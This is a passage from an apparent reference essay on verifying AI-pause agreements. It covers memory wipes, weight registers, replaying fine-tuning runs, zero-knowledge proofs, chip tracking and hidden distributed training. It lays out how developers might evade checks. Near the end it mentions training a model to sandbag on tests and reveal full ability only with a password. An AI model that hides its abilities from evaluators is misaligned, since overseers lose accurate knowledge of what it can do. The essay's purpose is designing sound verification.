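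The project graded uncertain is memory wiping, which would regularly erase anything a company had hidden on its chips. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine must fill its whole memory with values calculated from that number. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. Recalculating a value takes longer than that, so the machine can only answer in time if it has stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

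Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on a Raspberry Pi (a very small computer) and on H200 hardware. Scaling up the results, Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. The disks take so long because they can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but it began to slow after about 12 GB and averaged about 170 MB a second over a terabyte. Data centres could avoid much of this delay by keeping disks outside the monitored racks.

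Wiping the memory once a day for 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the chips' time, which is tolerable. But Clymer wants wipes every few minutes if they are the main safeguard. Amodo also expects that a little under 1 GiB could remain unwiped, which is tiny compared with a frontier model but enough to hold the 400 MB adapter in the earlier example. Wiping would therefore restrict full fine-tuning more than it would restrict LoRA.

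Clymer suggests recomputation that leaves less than 0.01 per cent of the output traffic unexplained, as an alternative to frequent wipes or a nearly complete account of the computation. The prototypes he looked at left about 1 per cent unexplained, about a hundred times the limit. He first thought it an open question whether anyone could build adequate checks on short notice. In a later note he was more optimistic, especially about recomputation and checks on memory.

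Cryptography may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that an output came from approved weights without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,900 times as long as running the model normally, by this reference's estimate. This slowdown might be acceptable, since the developer would only have to prove a small sample of its outputs.

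### What changes when some fine-tuning is legal

Under an inference-only rule, a single output from unapproved weights is evidence of a violation or a technical fault. Once developers may fine-tune, new weights can be legal. Detecting training with a power sensor is no longer enough to show a violation either, because the verifier also has to find out whether the developer declared the run, how large it was and which model it changed.

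The taps are also harder to build for training than for inference. During inference, most of the useful evidence is text, which takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster cables that carry gradients and saved weights. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved problems with the second option, including whether the light in those cables would need amplifying after a tap splits it.

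RL causes a further problem, because the trusted computers need the exact weights that produced each rollout. One of the racks in the previous section would need about 16 days for 10^23 FLOP. If a run of that length updated the weights every five minutes, it would produce about 4,600 versions of the model, by this reference's calculation. For DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter, storing them all would take about 3,000 TB. The developer could store fewer versions and recreate the others by replaying parts of the training, but checking training that way is a separate and harder problem.

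### Whether to build inference-only checks first

Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration of inference-only monitoring, to test the approach and build confidence among governments and companies. This makes practical sense because the monitored groups of chips can be small, the traffic is manageable, and companies have their own reasons to want proof of which model is running. Much of the setup, including the hashes and the sealed room, would also be useful for checking training later.

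Elizabeth Lui, however, has warned against relying on inference-only checks, and several of the problems above are reasons for caution. If governments have only these checks when they negotiate a pause, they may choose a rule to suit them. They could ban all fine-tuning, which would prevent safety repairs, or exempt fine-tuning and leave it unchecked. The exemption would be worse, because a system that confirms that 95 per cent of the chips are serving an approved model could look like proof of a pause while the remaining chips did a large amount of RL.

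It makes sense to build the inference checks first, since nothing comparable for training is close to ready. But what governments claim those checks can do matters more than which system they build first, and a pause that permits fine-tuning shouldn't depend on inference checks alone.

One compromise (this reference's own suggestion) is to separate the two activities physically. Each company would do all its permitted fine-tuning, including generating RL rollouts, in a declared training area with a fixed number of chips. Everywhere else, only approved weights could run, and the inference-only checks would work as designed. The verifier would then need a way to let new weights out of the training area.

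### Registering each new set of weights

Two of Cankaya's example treaty rules could form the basis for this. Developers would commit the hashes of all their AI systems, including versions saved during training, to an independent body, and they could run only models on an approved list, even internally. This reference suggests also connecting the list to a run quota. Each permitted run would add one new hash of finished weights to the list, so the verifier would count new models rather than jobs.

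Under the earlier example's quota of four runs every 90 days, a developer would declare each run and name the registered model it started from. The developer could train in the training area for as long as the rules allowed, and restarting after a crash wouldn't count as another run. It would have to register the final weights before loading them onto chips in the rest of the data centre. A fifth hash within 90 days would be a violation.

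This partly answers the earlier objection that counting deployed weights would let companies train as many models as they liked for internal use. The same checks apply to every chip outside the training area, so the company's own researchers also have to use registered weights. A developer could still try many versions in the training area and register only the best.

| What the developer does | What the register would reveal |
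|---|---|
| Runs unregistered weights outside the training area | A mismatch, if the verifier samples enough outputs |
| Registers more models than its quota allows | The violation, immediately |
| Trains many versions and registers one | Only the registered version |
| Uses far more compute than the run's limit | Nothing |
| Trains on another model's outputs | Nothing |
| Names the wrong starting model | Nothing, from the hash alone |

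A hash contains no information about how the weights were produced, so one taken after a run of 10^19 FLOP looks just like one taken after 10^25. The verifier could compare the old and new weights inside the sealed room, but the size of the change wouldn't reliably indicate the gain in capability. A small adapter can add a valuable skill, while further training on ordinary text may change many weights without making the model much better.

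The register would also need rules for harmless changes. Companies often convert weights to a smaller number format before serving a model, which changes the hash. The trusted computers could repeat the conversion and list the result as the same model. Customers' adapters are a bigger problem, since a provider with 1,000 business customers would need 1,000 entries. The register could list adapters separately, without counting them towards the quota, if the company trains them in the training area, where they use some of the area's limited capacity.

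Unlike the register, that capacity limits total compute however the developer labels its runs. About 130 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could use up the example quota, so a developer with only that many in the training area couldn't greatly exceed the quota's total compute. But a very efficient developer might get up to 2.5 times as much from the same chips, and a verifier who wanted to rule this out would have to allow only about 50.

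A developer could still use the rest of the data centre for RL. An approved model can generate millions of attempts at coding problems on ordinary inference chips, and these attempts would pass every recomputation test because the approved weights produced them. The developer could then send them to the training area. To detect this, the verifier would need taps at the area's boundary and a limit on the text going in.

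If that link were limited to 100 KB/s, which Clymer considers sufficient for an inference rack, it could still let in about 190 billion tokens every 90 days, assuming four bytes per token. Generating that much text with a model that has 37 billion active parameters takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a seventh of one permitted run. However, if the developer sent only the best of every hundred attempts, producing the text could take a hundred times as much computation. The verifier would therefore have to sample the records of the inference chips as well, to find out where the text came from and how much the developer discarded.

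## Checking that a declared run kept to its limits

Suppose a developer declares a fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP, carries it out in its training area and registers the finished weights. The register shows only the hash of those weights, so the verifier needs other evidence to check that the run kept to its declared limits.

| What the verifier must establish | How a developer could mislead | Main check |
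|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Begin from a copy with undeclared extra training | Compare the hash with the registered model's |
| Data | Leave some of it out of the declaration | Rerun training with the declared data |
| Method | Declare an approved method and use a new one | Rerun training with the declared code |
| Total FLOP | Leave out steps or discarded rollouts | Count from the code, data and number of steps |
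| Final weights | Register a different model | Match the last checkpoint to the registered hash |
| No hidden run | Train a second model on the same chips | Account for all of the chips' time |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Its methods are meant for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and most permitted fine-tuning runs would be much smaller.

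### Replaying the run

The main check is replay, in which the verifier repeats some of the training and sees whether it gets the same weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed it for enforcing rules on large training runs, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check the data. Applied to a fine-tuning run, it would go roughly like this:

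1. Before the run, the developer sends the verifier hashes of the starting weights, the code, the settings and the data.
2. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends a hash of each one. A checkpoint has to include the running averages that the training procedure uses, as well as the weights.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
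4. The developer loads the checkpoints, code and data for those segments onto the trusted computers in the sealed room, which confirm that everything matches the hashes.
5. The trusted computers train from the first checkpoint of each segment and compare the result with the next one.

The developer has to commit to the whole run before the verifier picks which segments to check, or it could prepare honest versions of only those segments. The order of the data also matters, because a developer that could choose data after seeing the weights could construct a batch that pushed them in any direction. It could then invent a reproducible training path to a model it had really trained on other data. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, a hash of the whole dataset determines the order. Changing one letter of the data reshuffles all of it, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when the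 run reaches a given batch.

Shavit also considers a developer that reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last stopped. He proposes requiring every run to begin from random weights generated from a known seed. This can't work for fine-tuning, which always begins from a trained model. A pause has to rely instead on registering the starting weights and adding up the compute in each model's history.

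Choi and colleagues add a test that needs only inference and takes less compute, about 1.3 per cent of what the original training used. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, its loss on that text is unusually low. The verifier can measure this on 1 per cent of the declared data to detect checkpoints that the developer made up, or data that it claimed to use but skipped.

The loss test can't find data that the developer didn't declare. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, in 18 segments and secretly added data to one of them, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code. The test missed both additions. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it exposed the mismatch. The effect on loss that the test relies on was also weaker near the end of training, when the updates were small. Fine-tuning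 often uses small updates throughout, so the test may work less well on it.

### How many segments to rerun

The formula for sampling outputs works for segments too. With a fraction f of them false and k rerun, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the developer divides its run of 10^23 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments. This reference calculates the following chances of detection.

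| False segments | 30 rerun (3% of the run) | 100 rerun (10%) | 300 rerun (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

(The formula lets the verifier pick the same segment twice. Without repeats the chances are slightly higher, and 300 reruns would find a single false segment 30 per cent of the time.)

Sampling works well against a developer that falsifies a tenth of its run, but it would probably miss a small but important change. Under the earlier assumption, the alignment repair to Claude Opus 4.8 used about 24 million tokens. In a run of 450 billion tokens, harmful training of that size would fill about a twentieth of one segment, and 30 reruns would have a 3 per cent chance of including that segment. Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

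A developer that did this in all 16 of its runs in a year would face a 39 per cent chance of being caught at least once. That might deter a company that could lose its right to train, but a government that needed only one secret success might well take the risk.

If a pause permitted only small runs, a verifier could probably check every segment by rerunning it, even with RL rollouts included. Shavit and Choi both consider it impractical to rerun everything, because the verifier would need about as much compute as all the developers together. This is true for pretraining, but the objection is much weaker when every run is small. If 50 companies each used the example quota of four runs every 90 days, their 200 runs would take 14 million H100-hours. By this reference's calculation, about 6,500 H100s could repeat all of them in the same 90 days, and about 200 could repeat 3 per cent. These figures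 leave out RL rollouts, which could multiply them several times.

LoRA runs are hard to detect from outside but fairly easy to replay, partly because their checkpoints take much less storage than those of full fine-tuning. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,000 checkpoints from full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 10,700 TB. For the adapter in the earlier bandwidth example, 1,000 checkpoints would take about 3.2 TB, because the developer stores the frozen weights only once.

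### Getting exactly the same weights

Rounding differences between chips are a bigger problem in training than in inference checks, because each step starts from the result of the last and the differences build up. A verifier can accept the developer's weights if they are close to its own, but the developer may then be able to hide a small change within the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that other researchers have forged records that passed such approximate checks.

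One method lets an auditor repeat the training on a different type of chip and get exactly the same weights. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the differences between chips. Occasionally a value lies so close to the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers that two chips would round it in opposite directions. The trainer records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the rounding log came to about 20 MB per step.

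The method also helps settle disputes. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 segments, about ten comparisons are enough to find the first segment where the hashes differ.

GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. A larger test came in September 2026 from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The team fixed the order of every sum and every random draw, so anyone can rerun any step on common hardware, including ordinary processors and Apple's chips, and get the same weights down to the last bit. Auditors can share the work by certifying different steps. But training this way cost about five times as much as optimised training, and the test covered only pretraining.

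Making a run exactly repeatable slows it much less when both sides use the same type of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion parameters. It would therefore make sense to equip the sealed room with the developer's type of chip. The slowdown could be larger for models so big that several chips share each layer, because the standard software for combining the chips' results runs much slower when it has to be exactly repeatable.

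Even then, some honest runs won't match. At large data centres, a chip silently makes an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes 70,000 H100-hours, so the verifier should expect roughly one to seven errors in it. If the verifier accepted every isolated mismatch, a developer could pass off a deliberate change as a hardware fault. How to tell the two apart is an open problem, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

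### Replaying reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer has all the training data before the run starts. Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover RL, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run and the developer can't commit to that data in advance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a way round this. A model uses random numbers when choosing each token, so the same weights, prompt and seed should produce the same rollout. The developer could commit to the seeds and the scoring rule beforehand, and the verifier could regenerate the rollouts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would begin with maths and coding problems that a fixed program can score, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1. If another model does the scoring, the verifier has to check that model too.

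Replay is much harder when the model uses tools during training. A model that searches the web in March will find different pages in May, and a program that finishes just in time during training may time out during the replay. The developer could record every tool response and let the verifier use the recordings in the replay. But this would show only that the model acted as claimed when it received those responses. A developer could fill a fake web page with solutions written by a stronger model, and the replay would still match.

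Sealed environments would solve much of this, because a developer can commit in advance to the software an environment runs but not to what the internet will contain. A ban on internet access, like the one OpenAI imposed for security, would also make RL runs easier to check, though it would rule out training on live websites.

Replaying the updates also misses rollouts that the developer generated and threw away, which can account for most of the compute. This reference suggests deriving each rollout's random seed from the problem number and the attempt number. If the training data includes attempt 57 at a problem, the verifier can then count all 57 attempts towards the limit, even if the developer hid the failures.

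### Looking for a second run

A developer could pass a replay and still have trained another model on the same chips. The replay gives some evidence about this because it shows how fast the declared training can run. Suppose the developer reports that its chips ran at 20 per cent of peak speed, but identical chips in the sealed room reach 40 per cent with the same code. Half of the declared time is then unexplained, which is enough for a second run of the same size. The verifier can ask the developer to account for that time, which may have an innocent explanation such as crashes.

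Shavit proposes a separate check on the rest of the developer's chips. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to explain what they found. He estimates that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency has, could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end. By the same formula, catching a run of 10^23 FLOP would take about 23,000 inspectors, so the continuous monitoring described earlier looks far more practical for fine-tuning.

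### Proofs that hide the code and data

Replay requires the developer to bring its most valuable secrets into a facility that it doesn't fully control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partial rerunning in a data centre that both sides trust as moderately feasible and one to five years away. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that the run kept to its limits without revealing those secrets.

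Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C, and each has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 550 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 200 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes commitments that fix its weights, data and intermediate results without revealing them. It then answers random challenges about them. The answers fit together only if the calculation was right (except with a negligible probability), and they disclose nothing else.

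Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, produced the first such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, including the backward pass and the update, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 10^22 FLOP run would take as much chip time as training a model with 10^25 FLOP. Another system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. That is still far too slow for most permitted runs, but proving a small repair might be manageable.

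These systems also convert the model's numbers into whole numbers first, because ordinary rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ in the test above even when C is correct. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving that random samples of the chips' actual arithmetic are correct. The developer would commit to its model design, data and starting weights. During training, the chips would hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and a separate device would hash the traffic between machines. The verifier could then challenge any step. The developer would rerun that step on its own chips and prove that randomly chosen numbers matched the hashes and followed from the declared calculation. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the numbers is 10^−20.

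For a $100 million pretraining run of a 405-billion-parameter model, the estimated increase in training cost is 2 to 10 per cent, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. A reasonable mix of challenges would add about $326,000. The slowdown from repeatability was measured on a much smaller model, and most of the other figures are projections. A working prototype is expected to take about 36 months.

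The developer commits to a maximum FLOP count at the start, and each proof includes a running total that may not exceed it, which would suit a per-run cap particularly well. Undeclared data is also easy to find if the developer spreads it through the run. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, checking Q random inputs finds some of the extra data with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99 per cent chance if the developer used twice the declared data, but it takes 49 if it used only 10 per cent more than it declared.

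The design doesn't yet cover most of the fine-tuning that would need checking during a pause. It covers pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. That excludes DeepSeek-V3, and RL remains an open problem. The method would presumably also work for supervised fine-tuning of a dense model, which uses the same mathematics as pretraining. But the device that hashes traffic can't observe what happens inside a machine, and a fine-tuning run that fits in one rack might send very little traffic for it to record. The biggest technical risk is that, as of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters.

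### Small runs can still be dangerous

A verifier who had replayed every step of R1's own training would probably have certified it as within MIRI's post-training limit, even though the training made the model much more capable. Replaying a run can confirm that it was small without showing that it was harmless. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish checking that a developer followed a technical rule from showing that the rule addresses the danger.

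To learn what a run did, the verifier has to give the same tests to the starting and final models and compare the scores. The developer should commit to the final weights before it sees the questions, or it could train the model to give the answers it wants the verifier to see. The verifier should also compare the final model with the version that existed when the pause began, because small gains can add up over several runs. If each run could add one point on the capability index, a developer using all 16 runs in a year could gain 16 points, almost the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch AI's version of the index.

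*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-knowledge version of this procedure. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor picks the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The developer can also prove that the model improved on an earlier committed version. The main calculations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and the proof doesn't need more computation if the training run was longer.

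The scores, however, come from the model's loss or its predictions on fixed texts. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 would barely have shown up in a loss test. To test for dangerous abilities, the model has to work through long tasks, and proving that it generated a whole text has been slow. Xia and colleagues list a system that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute for models with under 300 million parameters. At that rate, a million tokens of testing would take four to eight days. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would reduce the time to about five hours. Until such speeds are common, it is simpler to run the tests in the sealed room.

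Tests can also miss small gains. If a model's success rate on 1,000 tasks rises from 40 to 43 per cent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the two results are independent, so it could easily be chance. The verifier would need about 2,100 tasks for a three-point gain to equal two standard errors. Using the same tasks before and after fine-tuning reduces the standard error, because the two versions of the model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

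A bigger worry is that a developer could train a model to do badly on anything that looks like a test and perform at full ability only when the prompt contains a password. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests. If a run included thousands of hacking exercises, the auditor should test the model's hacking ability, whatever purpose the developer declared. The rules should also give evaluators enough compute to fine-tune a copy of the model in the sealed room to bring out hidden abilities.

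The verifier could wait until the replay and the tests are complete before adding the new hash to the approved list, so that the developer couldn't use the model for its own research in the meantime. For an urgent repair, the verifier could approve the weights provisionally and withdraw approval if a test later showed a substantial gain.

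## Fine-tuning on chips that nobody monitors

A verifier can only check chips it knows about. A developer who wants to avoid the checks can train somewhere else, and a fine-tuning run doesn't need many chips. Spread over 90 days, a run of 10^23 FLOP requires

10^23 / (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s

which 33 H100s deliver at 40 per cent of peak speed. They would fit in five ordinary servers and draw 30 to 50 kilowatts with their cooling, about as much as one fast charger for electric cars. At the hardware prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, they would cost about $1.7 million. These figures are this reference's own calculations, as are the numbers of runs given below.

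### Finding a hidden data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure all new chips go to those sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They ask which problem becomes unsolvable first as the compute needed for a dangerous run falls.

Finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail, because the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other building. Inspectors can keep control of monitored sites because they can always cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

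| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Runs of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, rare on such a small building | 310 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 31 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 3 |

Satellites seem able to detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They stress that the figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the example run needs 300 times fewer chips than a data centre of that size holds. Electricity records wouldn't help much either, since the United States has millions of commercial customers in the 100-kilowatt range,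 and the example site would use less than half that much power.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

### Tracing the chips instead

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The underlying data, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

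Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has listed yet. Still, a million H100s could complete about 31,000 runs of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location isn't always. Researchers had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, though they had looked only for large sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI doesn't include smuggled chips in its figure for China.

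A global register of chips would reduce the number that nobody monitors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes such a register, along with records of every transfer and identity checks on people who buy chips or computing time. The checks on computing time matter because a developer could rent chips instead of buying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that someone could divide a training run among several cloud companies and stay below each one's reporting threshold. Cloud companies would have to pool their customer records to notice this.

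The register would also need a way to confirm that chips are where their owners claim. Tavenner describes research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that assessed five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks were good enough. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

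In November 2026, Congress was considering such checks as part of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the proposed Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster said the company's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

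The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, and a pause would need something broader. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the act that covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also accepts "periodic" audits instead of pings. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips first.

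Location checks also depend on the chip's own software, and many of the chips already in use can't be upgraded to support them. Tracking would therefore work best on future chips, and a developer planning a secret run could use old ones. Tracking can make a large secret project very difficult, but it would have to be almost perfect to prevent a small one. Even if a register located 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 20,000 would be enough for more than 600 runs of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

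### Training spread across many small sites

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. A developer who linked many smaller sites over the internet would therefore break the rule. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the rule would be hard to enforce. No single site would look illegal, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

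The 25-gigabit figure reflected a belief that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training large models. Newer methods need much less communication. The full paper behind the post, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates training runs of up to about two years on unregistered sites. It estimates that a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion.

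The higher estimates are speculative. The largest published run of the kind the simulator models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* similarly puts the largest successful decentralised run at only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. This makes secret pretraining less worrying, but not secret fine-tuning, because 0.1 per cent of 10^26 FLOP is 10^23, equal to MIRI's post-training limit. Fine-tuning and RL are also easier to spread across sites than pretraining, according to the paper.

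MIRI has responded by adding a memory limit, so owners would also have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original rule an unregistered site could hold a much larger model than MIRI intended. The post says that with the change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. The full paper, published a month later, puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

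The memory limit affects fine-tuning mostly by restricting which models fit on one site. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to fully fine-tune a model with 80 billion parameters. LoRA needs far less memory, so DeepSeek-V3 would fit at one byte per parameter. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), would not fit. A developer could compress the model or divide it between sites, but would lose quality or speed. The limit therefore gives some protection against secret fine-tuning of the largest models, though MIRI designed it for pretraining.

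### Inspections and whistleblowers

MIRI also relies on people to expose secret training. Its draft would protect and reward researchers who report violations, and let the United States and China demand inspections of suspicious sites. Finding one site could lead inspectors to the rest. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, so somebody would reveal it.

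That number looks too high for many of the runs that matter. In the full paper's example, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 34 sites, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. A fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP would need two or three sites, and five people could probably look after them.

If each person involved had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 people would almost certainly be reported that year, while one with five people would have about a 5 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and rewards could make each person more likely to report. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to illegal chip exports.

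*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against governments, because an insider in a state project abroad is much harder to reach and protect. It gives inspections a medium rating against both. The United States and Russia set a precedent by carrying out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022, but their inspectors had a list of bases to choose from. A government would need a tip, a suspicious purchase or some other lead before it could request an inspection of an office with five servers in the basement.

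The paper doesn't recommend watching internet traffic for signs of secret training or slowing ordinary connections. It says the monitoring would be easy to evade, and slower internet would be a huge burden on everyone else.

### What open-weight models change

A developer who secretly trained a model from random weights with 10^23 FLOP would get a very weak one. But the developer could instead start from an open-weight model that somebody else has already pretrained. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training recent open-weight models at more than $100 million. By the earlier estimate, a 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning run costs about $100,000 in compute, or about a thousandth as much. A pause therefore can't rely on the cost of pretraining to keep small groups out.

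The best open models are quite close to the frontier. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

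The gap depends on what people measure. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. For hacking and other cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay, while the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap is probably larger.

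A small run wouldn't close an 8-point gap with more of the same RL. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's data. If a tenth of that was RL, another 10^23 FLOP would add about a third of a point, using the rough formula from earlier (5 points for every tenfold increase). Gaining 8 points would take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 7,300 H100s running for 90 days. A site of that size is close to what satellites can already detect.

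Secret fine-tuning is more worrying when someone has a new training method or wants a skill the model has had little training in, because the formula doesn't cover those cases. Other changes need very little compute. Semafor notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails, and no realistic compute limit would prevent that.

### Keeping the best weights out of reach

Small groups don't have the strongest models, which helps a pause, but this advantage lasts only if developers stop releasing stronger weights. The leading open models come from China, so a pause that covered only American companies would let those models catch up. They are currently about three months behind the best public American models, so by the end of a six-month American pause, anyone could be able to download a model as good as the best public American one was when the pause began.

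An agreement that included China could restrict new releases of open-weight models. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop large companies from training new ones after 2030, though Astral Codex Ten says the plan wouldn't involve hunting for existing ones. That seems realistic, since nobody could find and delete every copy. But waiting until 2030 would give developers several more years to release better models for others to fine-tune. The politics are also difficult. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights this year and decided against it.

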